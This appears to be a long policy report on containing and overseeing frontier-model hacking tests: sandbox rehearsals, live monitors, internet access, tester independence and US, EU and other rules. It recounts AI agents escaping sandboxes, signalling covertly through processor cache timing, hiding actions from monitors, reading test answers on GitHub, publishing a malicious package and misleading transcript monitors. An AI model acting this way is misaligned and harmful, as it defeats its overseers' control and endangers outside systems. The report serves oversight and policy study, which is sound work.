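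Anthropic's rules for outside testers are the most detailed. Before a run, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, and tells it to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise this check, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester must also confirm that the task has a solution.

The rules also change what testers tell the model. A prompt must list the permitted targets and actions, and give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). This is sensible because an instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake.

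Confirming that the environment is sealed should catch an error like the one at Irregular. A rehearsal is less likely to catch a breakout like OpenAI's, because the real test may involve far more attempts. If a model escapes in 1 of every 500 runs, 20 rehearsals would miss the problem about 96% of the time, but 2,000 real runs would produce at least one escape about 98% of the time. The gap should be smaller in practice, since a model told to escape will probably succeed more often than one that is merely stuck on a task. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length for this reason, but Irregular usually has only two or three days for the whole evaluation.

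OpenAI has put much more computing power into such rehearsals. It had teams of agents, based on its models with the strongest hacking skills, look for weaknesses in its research environments. The agents found zero-days and ways out of virtual machines, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). They also found that isolated agents could communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

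OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost every one of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network. It also says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. That claim depends on the monitors as much as on the barriers, so it doesn't prove that the environment was sealed.

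AISI's own review missed a simple router mistake that gave both Astra models a head start in Zero Energy. The models exploited it in November, after AISI had tightened its controls. The mistake was inside the simulated network and exposed nobody outside it. But a similar mistake at the outer boundary could have been serious, which is a good reason for someone other than the designers to check that boundary.

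It is also unclear who is responsible for these checks. Anthropic's rules assign most of them to the outside tester and do not commit Anthropic to repeating them. Irregular's plan to agree each set-up with its customers would help, since a misunderstanding between the two companies contributed to the earlier incidents. However, unless someone tests the connection, a written agreement that a machine is offline could be wrong, just as a prompt could.

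### Watching a run and stopping it

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor their tests live but stop them differently. Anthropic's classifier checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI's system passes suspicious activity to increasingly powerful automated investigators and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the earlier burden of proof. In June, on-call staff let a run continue after an alert because they judged that it didn't need to stop.

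The whole process could still take about an hour. That might be quick enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but 15 outside systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package in the roughly one hour it was available. Blocking an action before it runs is much safer when a single upload can cause harm.

Automatic blocking can distort a capability score because legitimate hacking looks suspicious. If a run has 500 legitimate actions and the classifier wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000, about 39% of such runs will end early. At 1 in 10,000, about 5% will. Counting these runs as failures would underestimate the model's ability. It is better to report interrupted runs separately and repeat those where the alarm was false.

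Both companies have tested their monitors on past incidents. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face activity, it got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the original breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in its incidents. The results are encouraging, but the companies built the monitors after learning what had happened, so a replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar attack.

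The escape on 20 September is better evidence because nobody had staged it. OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The isolation had failed and the model had reached an outside chatbot, but staff could investigate during the run.

Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning are less dependable. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind that review transcripts after a run, and they missed the malicious-package incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from UK AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behavior are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Testers therefore also need monitors that check commands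 and network traffic, which are harder for a model to explain away.

Testers also need to check that they can stop a run. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's rules require outside testers to be able to end a run that goes out of scope, but don't require them to rehearse doing so.

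### Should tests have internet access?

Irregular argues for controlled internet access because real attackers can use the internet. Without it, a model may look less dangerous in testing than it will be in an attacker's hands. Many critics respond that realism isn't worth the risk to outsiders. Morris reports in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* that experts recommend air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, so that a single configuration error can't create an escape route. Morris also reports the objection that stricter tests can hide abilities researchers need to find before release.

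Full isolation can be expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that air-gapping AI data centres would mean stationing research teams inside them, and doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* also cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who considers sandboxing harder than the public assumes but still solvable. In a post described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), the engineer attributed part of the difficulty to the thousands of researchers who build and change the training environments.

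These are good arguments against air-gapping a whole research operation, but weaker ones against isolating a hacking test. Such a test needs a target network, a set of tools and a connection to the model. A tester can block everything else without moving any researchers. Because of the connection to the model, an "offline" test is usually not strictly air-gapped, and OpenAI's experience with its logging and authentication services shows that even a few useful connections need defending.

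None of the four testers now defends open internet access as a default, though Anthropic and OpenAI both leave room for exceptions. Anthropic will work with an outside tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI calls live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". It will keep its training offline until better safeguards justify more access, but it has not said what those safeguards would be. The remaining dispute is about when an exception is justified and who should approve it.

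Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a compromise proposed by the writer Ava Callegari. Testing would start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. Tests would access outside systems only in exceptional cases, which would require an explicit list of destinations and human approval for some actions.

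### What Zero Energy could and couldn't show offline

Zero Energy is strong evidence that a hacking test can reveal a serious danger without internet access. Both Astra models succeeded without it in every completed run. Internet access might have made the models faster, but AISI didn't need it to show that they could take over the protected part of the network.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret. With internet access, Sol could have looked up recent flaws that the range had not patched, downloaded an exploit for one, or perhaps found a better tool. Zero Energy shows only that Sol did not succeed with the tools and time it had. An attacker with Sol and an ordinary internet connection might succeed. Irregular's argument is strongest here, because a lab could mistake such a failure for evidence that a model is safe.

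The range also couldn't test how a model uses outside services during an attack. In the malicious-package incident, Mythos 5 needed an email account. It tried to get a phone number to register one and searched for cryptocurrency to cover the cost, then settled for a disposable email provider that the package registry had not blocked. Testers could imitate all these services, but a model can only use what they thought to include. OpenAI's "offline world" of saved web pages has a similar limit. A model can learn to search and browse there, but persuading a stranger or getting past a real company's fraud checks is much harder to imitate than reading a saved page.

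An offline test also doesn't establish how a model would behave if it believed that real people were at risk. It would be unacceptable to find out by connecting the model to real people who haven't agreed to take part. Researchers can instead vary the evidence in a simulation, as Anthropic did with its incident transcripts, though a model may still suspect that it is being tested.

The best approach is therefore to start offline and add access only when it could change a decision. If a model crosses a capability threshold offline, as it may well in a test like Zero Energy, the lab doesn't need a riskier test to decide on stronger protections. If it doesn't, the tester can add saved copies of relevant websites, then imitations of services such as package registries and email. The tester should allow live access only if an important question remains after that.

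Even then, a list of approved websites would offer limited protection. GitHub was an approved site in the Frontier Security test, and Kimi K3 used it to read the answers. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 used GitHub to send messages targeting a real project's maintainers. A download-only connection would have blocked those messages but still let Kimi K3 cheat. Testers have to decide which sites a model may visit and what it may read and do on each one.

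### What have outsiders confirmed?

Some of the measures are still unfinished. By early November, Irregular had not published the set-up records and white paper it had announced. According to Morris, OpenAI was reviewing its requirements for outside testers, including when they should stop an evaluation. In August, Anthropic was still writing companion rules for partners who use Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

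Organisations say they have adopted other measures, but outsiders have confirmed very little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out the most relevant outside check, a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. They also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings are of little use in judging the version OpenAI expanded afterward.

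Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents, but an accurate account of what went wrong would not show that the new classifier works. The NCSC brought outside expertise to AISI, but it is part of the same government and helped with the changes, so its support is not an independent audit. Morris cites an unnamed source who says that Irregular's environments are continuously reviewed with outside consultation, but nobody can check this without knowing who the consultants are.

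Outsiders also depend on the testers to disclose failures. EconoTimes, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google confirmed a Gemini model had reached systems at three companies during a test run by Irregular in May. Irregular has not given a total, so the public has to piece together the number of cases from its customers' statements and the press.

Outsiders could check several of these measures fairly easily. An inspector could try to reach a harmless outside address from the test machine, or stage a fake escape and time how long the alert takes. Neither check would reveal how a model's attacks work or expose a lab's most valuable secrets.

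## Who checks the labs and their testers?

An outside test is a real check on a lab only if the lab can't control what the tester finds or publishes. Most outside testers depend on labs for early access to models, and some also depend on them for money or permission to publish. Governments can interfere too. In 2026 the White House reportedly told the US testing centre to stop publishing its assessments and asked two labs to withhold new models from the British institute.

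| | Irregular | UK AISI | CAISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The labs, as customers | The British government | The US government | Mostly donors; labs provide free model use |
| Who grants early access | The lab | The lab, which may follow US government requests | The lab | The lab |
| Publication | OpenAI reviewed its GPT-5 report first | Publishes findings on named models | Halted in June 2026, with one known exception | OpenAI could block parts of its June 2026 report; Anthropic can't veto its embedded team |
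| Who can inspect the tests | Scenarios are private | Much of the software is public; the best tasks are private | Shares one cyber range with UK AISI | Publishes its scoring methods and their effect on results |

### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI says payment never depends on the result. But few companies train frontier models, so a firm like Irregular still has a strong reason to keep each customer happy.

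METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier labs' employees. Its funding page lists foundations, individual donors and UK AISI, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. But it uses many free tokens from the labs, and a lab that withdrew them could make METR's tests much more expensive.

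UK AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. CAISI gets $10 million, about one-eighth as much, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Public money removes the commercial motive but exposes a tester to politics. In April 2026, the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report. The director's replacement resigned after a few months.

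### Who grants access

Labs give outsiders early access voluntarily and can withdraw it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided. A tester can avoid depending on the lab's permission by waiting for the release and buying ordinary access, but then has to test the model with its safeguards on, which reveals less about its hacking ability.

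UK AISI's access also turned out to depend on a foreign government. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had the model. The omission mattered because Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test, and AISI couldn't check before release whether its successor behaved better.

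On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or US testers had finished testing Astra first.

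LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also attributes the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 to the White House request. This is plausible but unproven, because Anthropic withheld the model three weeks before the request became public. Anthropic's explanation, according to Reporter.gr, was that only US-based organisations had access at first and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

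The Telegraph, cited by LBC, reported that the White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, though ministers had never confirmed it had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. AISI's later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and of the model underlying Mythos 5.2 support the report that access was restored. The arrangement could change again, and the Indian Express quotes Narayan's warning that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

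### Who may publish

OpenAI has considerable control over what its assessors publish. Contract excerpts it released in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A tester could still find it especially hard to publish results about a model that a lab uses only internally, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

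METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR's informal understanding was that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

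Outside testers sometimes publish findings that a lab would dislike. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR's objections included the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic relied on.

In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI, the US government's own testing body, to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's role.

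Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but normal publication did not resume. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and on 8 November Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think closer ties with the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and funding, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings.

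The White House has also been secretive about how it wants models tested. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to release key documents about its voluntary framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

### Who can inspect the test itself

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, its open-weight model, shows how outsiders can check a test without repeating it. In 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be more dangerous, to see whether an attacker could raise it to the High level in areas such as hacking or biology. Few outside groups have the equipment to do this themselves. OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, who recommended improvements. It changed the final procedure, published which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why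 it had rejected the others. OpenAI set the terms of the review, but readers could at least see where it and the reviewers disagreed.

No comparable review of Irregular's private scenarios is public. Even the labs that used the scenarios and had a strong interest in their quality missed the open internet connections.

Inspection also takes time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack, but they had only six days on site, over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

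### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge and promised "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators can examine a model during training and question the people who built and tested it. A team that receives a finished model for a few days can do very little of this.

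The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. That objection clearly applies to Accenture, which has an interest in keeping the partnership as well as the fee.

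METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can't veto their reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level can also publish without approval, but those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need permission.

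OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The others have narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
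| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Not stated | Six weeks |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Mainly staff approved in advance | Not stated | Staff approved in advance |
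| Publication | No veto; redactions in set categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Not stated | No public results on models used only internally |

These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

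Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of the investigation. Apollo has some protection, as OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four partners but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

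Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and, according to the Australian think tank ASPI (2026), denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage others from speaking freely.

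The larger gap for hacking tests is that OpenAI's four agreements mainly concern how models behave and whether the company would notice bad behavior, not how well models can attack a network. An embedded evaluator with a wider remit could check what system cards often omit, such as how many attempts a lab made or whether refusals lowered a score. METR's remit at Anthropic seems broad enough for this. By 5 November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, neither about hacking.

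### When several labs use the same evaluator

OpenAI and Anthropic both use UK AISI, CAISI and METR as outside testers, and Irregular has tested models for at least four labs. An evaluator that works with several companies can recognise a weakness it has already found elsewhere. METR, for example, found flaws in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and one of its employees later helped test OpenAI's.

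Labs are also easier to compare when the same evaluator tests them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Four separate evaluators would probably have measured different things, and readers could not have told whether differences in the results came from the companies or the methods.

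The drawback of sharing a tester is that one mistake can affect every customer. Irregular's misconfigured scenario exposed the same outside company to models from several labs. Measurement errors can spread the same way. If a test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, two such tests with independent errors would both miss it only 4% of the time, but two labs using the same flawed test could both miss it 20% of the time. Using several testers doesn't remove the danger to outsiders, however. OpenAI disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond their intended boundaries at two testing partners.

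An evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Anthropic generally withholds details of its models' architecture from METR's embedded team because those evaluators may also work for other companies. It also bars other METR researchers from seeing the team's work. These precautions make leaks less likely, but they limit how much of what METR learns at one lab it can apply at another.

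### Confidential testing or public results?

Testers sometimes find flaws that attackers could use immediately. In July 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI disclosed the attack in September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Publishing it before OpenAI could fix the flaws would have endangered OpenAI's customers.

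Confidentiality can also give testers better access, because labs are more willing to share unreleased models and technical details with people who have to keep them secret. METR considers it reasonable for labs to check reports for accidental disclosures. Private tests also stay useful for longer.

One argument for publishing test results is that the hospitals and small businesses a model might attack have no say in a lab's decision to release it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US legal institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". US car-safety regulators publish their crash-test data, so buyers don't have to rely on the manufacturer. Outsiders can also challenge a poor test or a selective summary if the results are public.

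These arguments mostly concern different information. Attack code and unpatched flaws should stay private, at least until vendors have fixed the flaws. A tester's overall conclusion and the limits on its access rarely help an attacker, so there is little reason to let a lab or a government suppress them. METR stated that no information redacted from its report on the four companies was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers can't check this, but they at least know whether METR thinks the missing material matters.

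## What do governments and industry bodies require?

Legislators have mostly let labs choose how to test a model's hacking ability. Laws in the EU and California require the largest developers to assess the danger and report some accidents, and New York's will do so from January 2027. Guidance and voluntary agreements give more specific instructions but carry no fines of their own. The US government also runs hacking tests, but labs can decline to take part and officials keep the method secret.

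### Laws that carry fines

The EU's AI Act has the heaviest penalties. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose such a risk. Developers of these models must, under Article 55, evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents and secure the models against attackers. The European Commission can demand access to a model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

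Hacking tests have no agreed "state of the art", so the Commission would struggle to show that five attempts of 50 million tokens each were too few, though it could easily show that a lab had run no hacking test at all.

The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is somewhat more specific. It lists cyberattacks among four risks that signatories must always assess. Signatories also commit to drawing as much ability out of a model as a realistic attacker could, to using independent evaluators in most cases, and to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. Signing is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. In 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

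The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. They arguably did not cover the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. For each new frontier model, they must also disclose how they assessed catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore hold a lab to its own threshold policy, though the lab may still rewrite the policy if it publishes the change and its reasons.

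SB 53's reporting duty doesn't cover most of the accidents of 2026. It applies to "critical safety incidents", which generally involve death, injury, or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California could perhaps have applied that category to OpenAI's agents, but it would have had to show that they deceived OpenAI as well as that they broke out.

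New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The agreed version, which Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025, required large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would have made it easier to find out who they were and whether anyone had complained about them.

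Australia's plan fits the 2026 accidents better than SB 53 does. ASPI's *Cyber & Tech Digest* (2026) reports that the government wants a company whose agent goes rogue to notify both the victim and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Telling the victim directly matters because two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. The government also has an obvious local motive, since OpenAI had apologised for unauthorised access and late notification after a breach of Medicare statistics. In early October, the government hoped to introduce legislation before the end of the year.

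US Representative Ro Khanna has planned a much stricter federal law. According to ASPI, it would create an agency to license and audit frontier models, with independent auditors inside the labs and criminal penalties for knowingly disabling safeguards. It would require far more thorough outside checking than any of the state laws, but it was only a proposal in early October, and President Trump has rejected new federal rules.

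### The US government's hacking tests

The voluntary tests began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and a framework under which developers could submit models. The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model. The order's section on testing does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance.

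A White House official announced that the framework was finished by its deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The official did not explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The benchmarks and the threshold are classified under the order. The framework itself isn't, but the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

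According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". According to Fortune (2026), the companies invited to the White House agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. The NSA's deputy director also declined to name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

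The Next Web argues that secret benchmarks, a secret threshold and a 30-day preview act as a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. Companies can legally bypass it, but few would want to, because the government is also a customer and can ask for favours, as it did when it wanted models withheld from UK AISI. Keeping the tasks secret makes sense, because published tasks end up in training data, but that doesn't justify hiding the number of attempts, the token budget or the meaning of "state of the art".

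The framework does allow more time for testing. Thirty days is at least ten times as long as Irregular usually gets before a release, and would be enough for large budgets, several harnesses and proper transcript review. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies use the time this way.

Excluding open models is harder to defend, because testing before release is especially valuable for a model that nobody can recall afterward. The framework could not easily reach a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 two governments had to test after its release. But an American company planning an open release could have taken part.

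Before the June order, CAISI had made agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. An interagency group at CAISI was to let officials from across the government take part, including in classified settings, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It was unclear which testing standards CAISI would use. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that CAISI needed to publish what it was testing for as well as whom it was testing with. CAISI has since almost entirely stopped publishing model assessments.

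The executive order could also affect testers through criminal law. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. But the main US hacking statute generally requires intent, and a tester whose model escaped unexpectedly could argue that no person intended the break-in. The statute is therefore a poor substitute for a rule about containment.

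### The White House accord

In late September, Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal risk controls and external audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and rejected new federal rules, according to ASPI. The White House was considering a ten-person committee to oversee the accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated the draft, so a company subject to the oversight helped write the terms.

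The accord mainly helps with outside checking, because companies will find it harder to refuse external audits after signing a promise to allow them. But the usefulness of those audits depends on their criteria. An auditor could confirm that a lab followed its own testing policy without checking whether the policy allowed enough attempts to reveal what a model can do.

By November, Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST, its parent agency, was its acting director.

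### Ten practices for accidents during tests

The most detailed official guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 16 October 2026), covers what happens when a test goes wrong. CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, has said that the guidance applies particularly to unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Hacking tests typically use agents of this kind.

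The guidance covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's explicit or implicit limits through significant uninstructed actions. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas a computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The harm might be an unauthorised payment or message rather than a break-in.

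OpenAI's breakout clearly fits the definition. AISI's July incident does too, even though AISI found no resulting harm. The Irregular runs are harder to classify because the prompt told models to attack a company whose invented name matched a real domain, so an operator could claim that it had instructed the attack. The better reading is that the operator had authorised an attack only on the simulated company, and NIST, NSA and CISA specifically include agents that exploit a mistake in the set-up.

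When the NSA (2026) announced the practices on 20 October, it defined control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that escaped a sandbox but reached nothing important would count as a control incident under the guidance but perhaps not under the announcement. An organisation that relied on the announcement could therefore leave out many of the minor escapes that warn of a serious one.

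The National Law Review summarises all ten practices, which follow five stages:

- **Prepare** (practices 1 and 2). Testers design technical controls and get their staff ready. They use machines once and then discard them, block unintended communication between agents, and rehearse their response. Senior leaders approve the risk before a run.
- **Detect** (3 and 4). Testers monitor the model, the harness, the machine and the network. They plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't, and attack their own monitors to find weaknesses.
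- **Respond** (5 and 6). Testers preserve evidence, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its blocked actions. They shut down the affected run, pause similar agents and cancel any passwords the agent obtained. People check the key facts, with help from a model of a different family.
- **Recover** (7). Testers rebuild from a clean copy and confirm that monitors and shutdown controls work before restarting. They also check that the new controls would have caught the incident.
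- **Report** (8 to 10). Testers notify everyone whose systems the agent exploited, even if they weren't the final target. They meet their legal duties to report, voluntarily share further details with CAISI and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

These practices would have helped at OpenAI, where staff restarted the tests two days after finding a compromised service. But checking the new controls against the earlier incident would not have been enough, because the agents then used a different flaw. OpenAI's leaders would also have needed to know about the agents' message board to give meaningful approval.

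The guidance largely leaves each organisation to set its own severity scores for incidents, and lists severity scoring among the areas for future work. Two labs could therefore give the same escape very different scores, and only one of them might report it.

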